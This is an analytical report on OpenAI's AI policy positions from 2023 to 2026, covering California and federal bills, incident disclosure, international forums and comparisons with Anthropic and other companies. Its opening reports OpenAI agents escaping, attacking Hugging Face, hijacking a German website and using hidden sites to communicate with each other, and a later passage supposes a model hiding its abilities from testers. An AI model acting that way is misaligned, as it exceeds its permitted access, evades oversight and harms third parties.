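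OpenAI was less open about other incidents. In the spring, its agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. By 9 September, company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Reuters had also reported that the agents used more than ten other undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication earlier in the year.

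A company may need weeks to work out what its agents did, and publicising a security hole before the site's owner has closed it can make things worse. That is a good reason to tell the owner before the public, but a poor reason to stay silent until reporters find out. OpenAI was open about the breach its victim had already announced, but slow to mention the ones that were not yet public. Democrats in Congress have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

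### The August request

Days after the Hugging Face attack, Altman was holding closed-door meetings in Congress and the White House, where officials were finishing their voluntary testing framework. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* treated this as an attempt to control the rules. The timing looks bad, but officials had good reason to question him that week, so the fair complaint is that the meetings were closed to the public.

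OpenAI made its first public request on 21 August, when its global affairs team asked California, in a LinkedIn post, to strengthen SB 53. Constantin described it as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. It asked for two:

- Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models were still in training or evaluation.
- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that a model could not get around the company's own controls.

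The first change directly addresses the July failure. A developer that properly monitored its test runs might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and would at least have learned of the attack sooner than a week after it ended.

However, OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly. The law would cover conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The German case could have fallen outside this definition, because agents that took over a website to post messages might not have exposed anything confidential. Agents that left messages for each other on a site where anyone could post would not have bypassed any controls.

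In September Lehane described a broader duty. A developer would have to send an organisation prompt written notice if the developer's model got past the organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This version would probably cover the German website because it includes altering a system, but it would still require notice only to the victim. Lehane also supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but wrote that OpenAI was still working out which ones should count. He did not propose a duty to tell the public.

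### What Lehane asked for on 9 September

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national rules before it adjourned in December. He wanted the law to require:

- testing and independent assessment to common standards;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents;
- monitoring for misaligned behaviour, where a model pursues its objective in ways that violate human intent or set limits, with evidence that the safeguards work;
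- the written notice to victims described above.

These duties would fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. Lehane excluded start-ups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. He also warned against turning a safety law into a restriction on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks, and called for accountable public standards instead.

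He was less definite about stopping. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and said developers should put those bars ahead of faster progress. He also said nobody should let AI systems design their own successors without human help until that can be done safely. But he did not say who would judge whether a laboratory had missed a bar, or whether the law would then force it to stop. In the meantime, he wanted the laboratories to agree on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

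Lehane's September post named no federal bill, regulator or penalty, and it did not mention preemption or whistleblowers. A blog post doesn't need to include all of this, and he referred readers to the June blueprint, which covers most of it. However, the blueprint does not give the government power to block a release, and the September post does not clearly change that.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which flatters the company's record. He did not mention that OpenAI was not listed among SB 53's supporters in 2025, or that it had lobbied to change the New York bill.

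### Four California bills

In the same post, Lehane formally endorsed four California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature.

| Bill | What it requires, as OpenAI describes it | Who has to comply | OpenAI's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks | The assessors | 9 September, the day Newsom signed it |
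| AB 1405 | Registration, independence, transparency and accountability for AI auditors | The auditors | 9 September, the day Newsom signed it |
| SB 1119 | Age checks, risk assessments, audits, parental controls and content safeguards for children and teenagers using companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | Letter to Newsom on 28 August; he signed it on 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Screening to federal standards by gene-synthesis companies and makers of benchtop synthesis machines | Those companies | 9 September, after it had passed |

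By then OpenAI could no longer win the bills any votes and could influence only whether Newsom signed them. He signed two of them the same day, so he had probably already decided. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills earlier and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". That was candid, but he did not say which bills he meant, and earlier support would have been more useful to the legislators who wrote them.

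Three of the four bills place their main duties on parties other than OpenAI. AB 1864, for instance, applies to companies that make DNA to order. Screening their orders costs OpenAI nothing, and it is a sensible safeguard because it could catch an order from someone who had used a chatbot to design a dangerous virus and still needed the genetic material.

The two bills on assessors and auditors matter more to OpenAI than they appear to in the table, because the value of an audit requirement depends on the quality of the auditors. Lehane would have preferred a federal system for this. In July he warned states against "policy creep" and against carrying out highly technical reviews. Two months later he backed a Californian scheme for choosing the organisations that would do such reviews, and wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He had moved towards letting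 states add to the common standard, at least until Congress acts.

### The negotiations over SB 1119

SB 1119 is the most informative bill for understanding how OpenAI deals with lawmakers, because the company helped shape it and must obey it. Its supporters call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It requires companies to offer crisis support, verify ages, provide parental controls and limit advertising aimed at children. Companies are also liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, such as encouragement of self-harm, romantic role-play or emotional manipulation that isolates users from family and friends.

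Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, worked with the three legislators who wrote Adam's Law, Senator Steve Padilla and Assembly members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, quoted an unnamed source who described "moments of intense negotiation" but could not say which points were hardest. OpenAI said its role was to teach policymakers how the latest models worked and how a chatbot differed from social media. Its spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

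The final law still gives OpenAI one important thing it wanted by letting teenagers keep using ChatGPT. AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have let children use chatbots only if they met a standard that a language model could hardly meet. By contrast, a company can meet a duty to take reasonable measures even if its chatbot occasionally fails.

In its letter of 28 August, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. O'Leary listed seven provisions she approved of, from age checks to limits on advertising, but liability for harmful outputs was not among them. She also expected "opportunities to improve key provisions" while the state put the law into effect, so OpenAI may seek changes. Still, it accepted a law that gives it new duties and exposes it to lawsuits over the kind of harm it was already accused of causing. This is stronger evidence of cooperation than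 its support for the other three bills, though it is incomplete because no one has reported what OpenAI asked for in private.

### Competing explanations

Lehane attributed the September proposals to Astra's capabilities, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". He did not mention Hugging Face, which is odd because the duties he added to OpenAI's June proposals, on monitoring and notifying victims, match what had gone wrong there much more closely than they match anything about Astra's abilities.

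New evidence cannot fully explain OpenAI's turn to binding rules, which began before its agents escaped. On 3 June, more than a month before the attack, Altman was in Congress promoting recommendations that included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Models had already been improving quickly, so concern about their capabilities could have played some part in June.

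Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suggested a commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller developers could not easily afford monitoring during development, which would create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI said its own stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had made the same point as Kimura in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

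This argument is weak when applied to start-ups, because SB 53 already spares small developers most of its duties and Lehane wanted them exempt from the federal rules too. OpenAI would more plausibly gain an advantage over other large laboratories. It had already paid for much of the monitoring it wanted to make compulsory, so a legal requirement would mostly raise the costs of rivals that had not. Kimura himself said the rules could be both necessary and convenient for OpenAI.

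OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the California request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favoured safe development, a month after its models had hacked another company. Reuters pointed out, however, that federal requirements could hurt profits if they delayed new models. Investors might still prefer a known rule to the risk of a sudden crackdown. The evidence that the share sale motivated OpenAI is mostly its timing, and it does little to explain why OpenAI wanted these particular duties.

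The best-supported explanation for the change in June is that laws were coming anyway. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption" and that companies were growing impatient. A year earlier, when some Republicans in Congress wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, Lehane had written that OpenAI would "take direction from Congress" on how to reach a national approach, according to Forlini. By June 2026 Congress had failed to pass a moratorium and states had gone ahead with their own laws. In that position, a company gains more by helping to write the national law than by continuing to oppose state laws.

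This explanation fits the August request less well. California had no rule requiring developers to monitor models in training, and Newsom did not order his agencies to look at stronger measures until four weeks later. OpenAI may have guessed that new duties would follow the attack and tried to define them before others did, which would explain its narrow definition of an incident. It may also have been alarmed by what its agents had done. Its public statements don't show which motive it had, and its staff may well have had both.

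### The plan for after the midterms

OpenAI's team had been collecting new and repackaged policy proposals since August, to release after the elections of 3 November. Two days before the vote, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the plan, which included an attempt to influence Congress during the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new members in January.

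The main safety proposal was "speed limits", mandatory safeguards that would let people keep control of the most powerful systems. Lehane promised a more aggressive push in Congress and attributed the urgency to "rapidly advancing capabilities". He gave no figures or thresholds for a speed limit in the interview. OpenAI made similar arguments in its statement of 30 November.

Much of the rest concerned data centres, which had become unpopular with voters in both parties. OpenAI planned to offer agreements to the communities where it builds, and to propose state laws giving residents a meaningful say in projects and their benefits. Those laws would have some substance if they let residents refuse a project or enforce the promises made to them. OpenAI also wanted people to call the buildings "AI compute campuses", which is public relations.

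On the day OpenAI backed the four California bills, Lehane wrote that a good framework should reduce the concentration of power. Critics doubted that his later proposals would do so. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said he assumed mass adoption of AI would benefit society without requiring companies to share the gains with workers, according to Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center, OpenAI cambia registro*. She suggested corporate tax reform, incentives to keep human workers and limits on market power.

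### The memo to possible candidates

Brennan was responding to Lehane's essay "2028: The AI Election", which began as a private memo. Lehane had sent it to about six possible presidential candidates, some members of Congress and other influential figures, according to DC News' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, which relayed a Politico report based on an anonymous source. OpenAI declined to comment. Politico published the memo on 2 November, and the essay came out two days later.

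Lehane, a former press secretary to Vice-President Al Gore, predicted that AI would be the most important issue in 2028. He compared the period to 1932, when Franklin D. Roosevelt won the presidency and later created the New Deal. He argued that candidates should offer a "third path" between those who want no limits on AI and those who would leave control to "a self-appointed elite". He posed five questions for them about safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China.

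Lehane's advice to Democrats was sharper. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he imagined candidates at an early party event raising their hands for a moratorium on data centres, and the United States losing its lead to China six months later. Lehane wrote that supporting the moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", a vote that later damaged several Democrats with presidential ambitions.

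This forecast comes from a company that needs the data centres. The memo also relied on polls that Lehane had seen or commissioned. In those polls, 66% of voters supported continued AI development, including 53% who wanted stronger safeguards, and 24% favoured a pause. The figures support his case on safety rules better than his warning about data centres. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

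Lehane also wrote that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. Such operations may well exist, and candidates would want to know about them. But many Americans worry about their bills without any foreign influence, and Lehane accepted in the essay that projects should not pass extra costs to local residents. OpenAI reacted similarly to its nonprofit critics in 2025, when it suspected that a rival was funding opposition that mostly had other causes.

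On safety, the public essay asked for enforceable standards, independent assessment, public oversight and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to Jolyen in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. The request for ways to restrict or shut down systems goes further than the June blueprint. Brennan questioned how far to trust that request, given that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which contained a shutdown requirement. The memo and the essay center on the same five questions, so there is no sign that Lehane told candidates one thing and the public another.

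### Has OpenAI endorsed a federal bill?

Of the FRONTIER Act's provisions, OpenAI has backed only the independent audits. CBS News reported that Lehane supported them at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington on 15 September. OpenAI is not known to have endorsed the whole of that or any other federal bill that would impose safety duties on it.

OpenAI's lack of an endorsement for the FRONTIER Act is hard to square with the post of 9 September, in which Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned and wrote that OpenAI could not "let the perfect become the enemy of the good". The bill had been before the House since July. A company in a hurry could have endorsed it and listed its objections, much as OpenAI supported SB 1119 while hoping for improvements. OpenAI might answer that the bill was still changing, which was true, and that endorsing an unfinished text gives up influence over it.

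OpenAI has been more willing to support restrictions on other companies. In November it privately told lawmakers that it favoured tighter controls on China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, which cited Bloomberg. Lawmakers hoped to add three such bills to the annual defence bill, and Anthropic had publicly supported all three. OpenAI argues publicly that an American lead in chips gives developers more room to pace their work responsibly. The controls would mainly burden chip companies and their suppliers, and would hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

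If OpenAI endorsed Trahan's floor version of the FRONTIER Act, it would support binding duties without the protection from stricter state rules that it has sought since 2025.

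## Has OpenAI helped to build cooperation between countries?

OpenAI has proposed various forms of an international AI body since May 2023, but governments have not created one with the powers it first described. Over the same period, OpenAI urged the US government to stay ahead of China and to bar China from American AI. By September 2026, Altman was telling the UN Security Council that rival countries should work together. The United States and China had also begun a new dialogue on AI by then, but OpenAI has no known official role in it.

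### An agency on the nuclear model

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever set out the first plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and wanted the leading developers to coordinate. They suggested that governments could merge existing efforts into one project, or that developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

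They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The authority would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it identify projects and who was running them.

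The authors wanted this agency to focus on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. That limit was sensible because the American and Chinese governments will not agree on what a chatbot may say about politics, but both have reason to fear a system that nobody can control.

Companies were to start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules such an agency might impose, and countries would then pass laws. The voluntary step has partly happened, through OpenAI's testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI was slower to support the laws. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, and it did not ask Congress to require audits until 2026. No government or laboratory has adopted the yearly limit on capability growth.

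In July 2023 OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. This industry body works on safety research and good practice and shares what it learns with governments. It later helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, and Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024. The forum fits the 2023 call for coordination among leading developers, but all six companies are American and none of them can bind a government.

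### The forum Altman proposed in 2026

Altman still used the nuclear comparison in 2026, telling a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

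Nine days later, he took a milder idea to governments. At the G7 summit in France, he was the first chief executive to speak at a lunch for national leaders and AI companies, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, as quoted in Axios' *New global order* (2026). He asked for a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate.

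Lehane described it to reporters as a space for "the different democratic countries", and hoped its standards would help secure "continued access to the frontier models". The Trump administration had just cut off foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and foreign leaders wanted an assurance that this would not happen to them. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the same assurance, because it sells worldwide.

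On 1 July Altman published a fuller version in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that he now proposed a "US-led" forum that would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He thought the forum could also govern the laboratories and guard against "unsafe racing".

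Access is a strong incentive for a country with no frontier laboratory. It is a much weaker one for China, which has capable models, and it does nothing to restrain the United States. SiliconANGLE also noted that inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train models. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, called a similar G7 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "obviously self-serving" but argued that governments should accept the industry's offer and make the standards enforceable.

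In September OpenAI returned to the question of when AI development should slow or stop, and Lehane promised to seek compatible rules on this across countries. On 21 September OpenAI asked Washington to work with other countries on "global technical standards for frontier AI", including standards for systems that improve themselves, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that the release followed talks between American and Chinese officials.

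A shared rule on stopping AI development would need a common measure of danger and a way to check what rivals are doing. Technical standards could provide the measure, but governments would need something closer to the international agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 to do the checking.

### Rivalry with China

Altman was already arguing for a narrower group in July 2024, when he called for an American-led coalition in an op-ed described by Fortune (2024). In it, he warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons.

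The submission that OpenAI sent to the White House in March 2025, best known for its request for relief from state laws, went further. In it OpenAI wanted American AI to "prevail over" AI built by the Chinese Communist Party, and proposed sorting the world into three tiers for export controls:

- Tier I, for countries that commit to democratic principles in their use of AI, would have no national caps on computing power.
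- Tier II, for countries that had let controlled chips reach China, would face stricter security rules and get help in moving up.
- Tier III, for China and a few countries aligned with it, would be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems".

OpenAI also asked Washington to coordinate global bans on Huawei chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese government. It suggested that data centres in Tier I countries might have to exclude Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. According to Fortune (2025), many people took this as a dig at the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI wanted freer chip sales to most of the world and none to China, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits and Google disliked the existing export rule altogether.

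Some of these concerns were reasonable. Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to hand over user data, and a government has good grounds to keep such a system out of its power grid. But OpenAI also asked American diplomats to keep representing "American company interests in safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage "pro-growth" policies among foreign regulators. Any global community would have to agree on its safety rules in standards bodies like these, where OpenAI wanted the US government to advocate for American firms.

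OpenAI still takes this approach. In November 2026 it privately favoured tighter controls on China's access to chips, and Lehane warned presidential hopefuls that the United States could lose its lead.

### The country partnerships

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens, a start-up fund, and help with local data centres (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI promised to coordinate the partnerships with the American government and later wrote that it was consulting the officials who oversee export controls. Lehane said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI (Maginative, *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*).

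Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Estonia is putting an education version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. Norway and the United Arab Emirates are getting data centres.

These deals may well benefit the countries involved, but they do little to build cooperation between them. Each is an arrangement between one government and OpenAI, and does not require Estonia and Norway, for example, to agree on anything. The deals look more like export promotion, in a market where China is also competing. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

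OpenAI also uses the label "democratic" loosely. The first partnership was with the Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI can answer that it judges countries by how they use AI, not by their form of government, and one of its principles is that governments must not use AI to amass control. It would struggle to enforce that principle against the Emirates, which agreed to invest in Stargate in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

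### A global community or a club of allies?

Suppose engineers at a Chinese laboratory discover that a new kind of model can hide its abilities from testers. If China belongs to an open community, they can report the finding to a body that American laboratories also use, and everybody can fix their tests. If countries instead form a club of allies without China, the engineers have nobody to tell, and the members may learn of the problem from an accident. The one advantage of a club is that its members can exchange secrets, such as ways to break a safeguard, that no government would give to a rival.

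OpenAI's proposals fall at different points between the two.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What members would get or accept | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| International authority, May 2023 | Every project above a threshold | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | Inside, like everyone else |
| Export tiers, March 2025 | Countries committed to democratic AI principles | American chips and models | Excluded |
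| G7 forum, June 2026 | "Nations", according to Altman; "democratic countries", according to Lehane | Testing standards and analysis of risks | Unclear |
| US-led forum, July 2026 | Nations and companies that follow the rules | Standards, analysis, access to the technology | Possible in principle |

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "seek to create a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges". The pledge sets no political test for members, although the Charter does include such a test elsewhere, offering to help a rival project only if it shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety. The pledge is therefore better read as describing a community open to any country. Because OpenAI promised only to "seek to create" this community, it could begin with a few countries. A forum that China could join by accepting its rules would be consistent with the pledge, but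 one that permanently banned China would not.

### Is a coalition the only realistic start?

The case for starting with allies is mostly about what governments will accept. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) saw a widening divide between the United States and China at that summer's AI summits, even as a UN forum on AI advanced. A body that waited for both governments to join might never open. American labs also build many of the strongest models, so rules among the United States and its allies would cover much of the danger. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which is about building AGI jointly, makes the general point that one should judge such a coalition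 against its realistic alternatives, including a project run by the United States alone and one led by the UN.

But China takes part in all three systems that Altman cited as precedents in the Financial Times: aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. It also takes part in the Financial Stability Board, the G20 body to which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum at the G7. The United States and the Soviet Union were both members of the IAEA when it began in 1957, while they were building up their arsenals.

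Critics also object to the talk of a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race is "not a law of nature" and results partly from the companies' own choices. If American officials believe that China must not catch up, they will treat any shared limit as a loss. Chinese officials who read OpenAI's submission have reason to suspect that "standards" means containment. OpenAI has also cited the race to argue against state safety laws.

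It is hard to say how much damage this has done. Washington restricted chip sales to China in 2022, before OpenAI had made any of these requests, and the two governments still held talks on AI in 2024 and 2026. OpenAI also argues that a lead in chips gives American developers room to slow down. That could be true, but only if they use the lead to do so, and OpenAI gave Washington little reason to slow down when it said in 2025 that the lead was narrow and shrinking. Beginning with allies is defensible, but asking for China's exclusion while calling for global standards is much harder to defend.

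### The Security Council and the talks with China

Altman's speech to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 came closest to the wording of the 2018 Charter. He said that "countries who compete and don't always like each other very much" had cooperated before over powerful technologies and should do so again. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei, speaking for Anthropic, was more specific, asking for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common tests, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation.

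The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and held more in September 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

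The American aims are more modest. Before another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences. These aims would not create a shared rule on slowing down, though a way to alert each other would be useful if another company's agents escaped as OpenAI's did in July.

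OpenAI's visible role has been peripheral. One of its executives was "cautiously optimistic" about the talks and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). Altman attended the White House dinner for Xi along with Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Officials may have read OpenAI's proposals on standards, but there is no public evidence that they used them.

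A less official contact may matter more. Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026) reported that a Beijing-based safety group met OpenAI employees in October and discussed coordinated international efforts to slow advanced AI. The report comes from a small local outlet and has no known confirmation. If it is accurate, OpenAI's staff have talked with Chinese counterparts about a subject the company wants governments to agree on.

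## How does OpenAI's record compare with other AI companies', and what explains it?

OpenAI's policy positions since 2024 are fairly typical of the large American AI companies. It has usually been more open to regulation than Meta and less open than Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic was clearest on 21 August 2024, when OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in its letter to Wiener and Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

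### Five companies, six decisions

No large technology company publicly supported SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. An Assembly committee listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed and Meta as having "concerns". Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter about its "significant concerns" in June 2024. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Kwon gave a similar warning about engineers leaving the state.

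The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws divided the companies more sharply in 2025. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Google had already asked the White House for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the moratorium in a New York Times essay. OpenAI had asked for preemption without endorsing a ten-year ban.

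The companies kept trying after the Senate rejected the ban. An August 2025 Bloomberg report, published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *OpenAI, Meta и Google се съпротивляват на идеята за щатска регулация*, said technology companies had persuaded White House advisers to put a version of it in Trump's AI plan. The plan told agencies not to send AI funding to states with overly restrictive rules.

Companies also spend their political money differently. Meta set up two super PACs in 2025, one of which pledged "tens of millions" to state candidates, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million a quarter on lobbying since 2021, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI,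 Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed, 21 August 2024 | "Support if amended", 23 July 2024; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, 21 August | Opposed unless amended, mid-2024 | "Concerns", June 2024 | Lobbied against it or belonged to groups that did, mid-2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's letters; Transformer; Washington Examiner |
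| Moratorium on state laws | Asked for preemption, March 2025; did not commit to a ten-year ban, May | Opposed, June 2025 | Lobbyists urged it, June 2025 | Lobbyists urged it, June 2025 | Lobbyists urged it, June 2025 | OpenAI's submission; Altman's testimony; New York Times; Financial Times |
| SB 53 | Asked to comply through other agreements, 11 August 2025 | Endorsed, 8 September 2025 | Not a listed opponent, 9 September 2025 | Not a listed opponent, 9 September 2025 | Not a listed opponent, 9 September 2025 | OpenAI's letter; Anthropic's post; Senate Rules Committee |
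| EU Code | Signed by 1 August 2025 | Signed by 1 August 2025 | Signed by 1 August 2025 | Refused, July 2025 | Signed by 1 August 2025 | European Commission; Meta's statement |
| Government testing | US agreement, 29 August 2024 | US agreement, 29 August 2024 | Early access for Britain, June 2023 | Not in the US announcement of August 2024 | Not in the US announcement of August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute; British government |
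| Political spending | $1.53 million on lobbying, third quarter of 2026; Brockmans' $25 million, 2025 | $2.11 million on lobbying, same quarter; $20 million to a campaign group, February 2026 | Over $3 million a quarter on lobbying, as of 2026 | $5.9 million on lobbying, third quarter of 2026; two super PACs, 2025 | At least $2 million a quarter on lobbying, as of 2026 | Infobae; UA.News; Gold; Lau and colleagues; Anthropic's announcement |

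OpenAI's record was close to Anthropic's on testing and the EU Code, and closer to Google's on state law. Its subpoenas to nonprofits, which are not in the table, were probably its most unusual conduct.

### Anthropic and the two California bills

Anthropic began by asking Wiener to weaken SB 1047. On 23 July 2024 its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote that the company did not support the bill as it stood and would commit to backing it only if legislators made all the changes it wanted (Anthropic's "support if amended" letter). Under the proposed changes, a company would write and publish its own safety protocol. The state could act before a catastrophe only if the company failed to publish or follow the protocol, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if a terrorist had carried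 it out.

Dempsey defended this by arguing that courts would not blame a laptop's maker for an attack planned on the laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it, but that an AI developer can train its model to refuse and so has a duty to try. He also wanted to drop the proposed regulator, exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

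Wiener accepted many of the changes. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline and the protection for contractors. Amodei told Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had proposed. He still worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. He was "not certain" of his overall judgement and did not ask Newsom to sign.

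Amodei also addressed OpenAI's main argument. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time and suggested that California use guidance from the federal testing institute. Anthropic proposed specific changes to legislators, which Kwon's letter did not.

A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, three days after Wiener removed its audits and cut its maximum penalty. The bill now closely resembled Dempsey's plan. Companies would choose the contents of their safety frameworks, the deadline for most incident reports was 15 days, and the whistleblower rules left out contractors. But the bill lacked the liability for catastrophes that Dempsey had called the core of his proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices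 and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 penalises companies that break their own frameworks, but a company with a weak framework can easily comply. Adding liability was not among the three improvements Anthropic suggested when it endorsed the bill.

### Does Anthropic's lobbying serve Anthropic?

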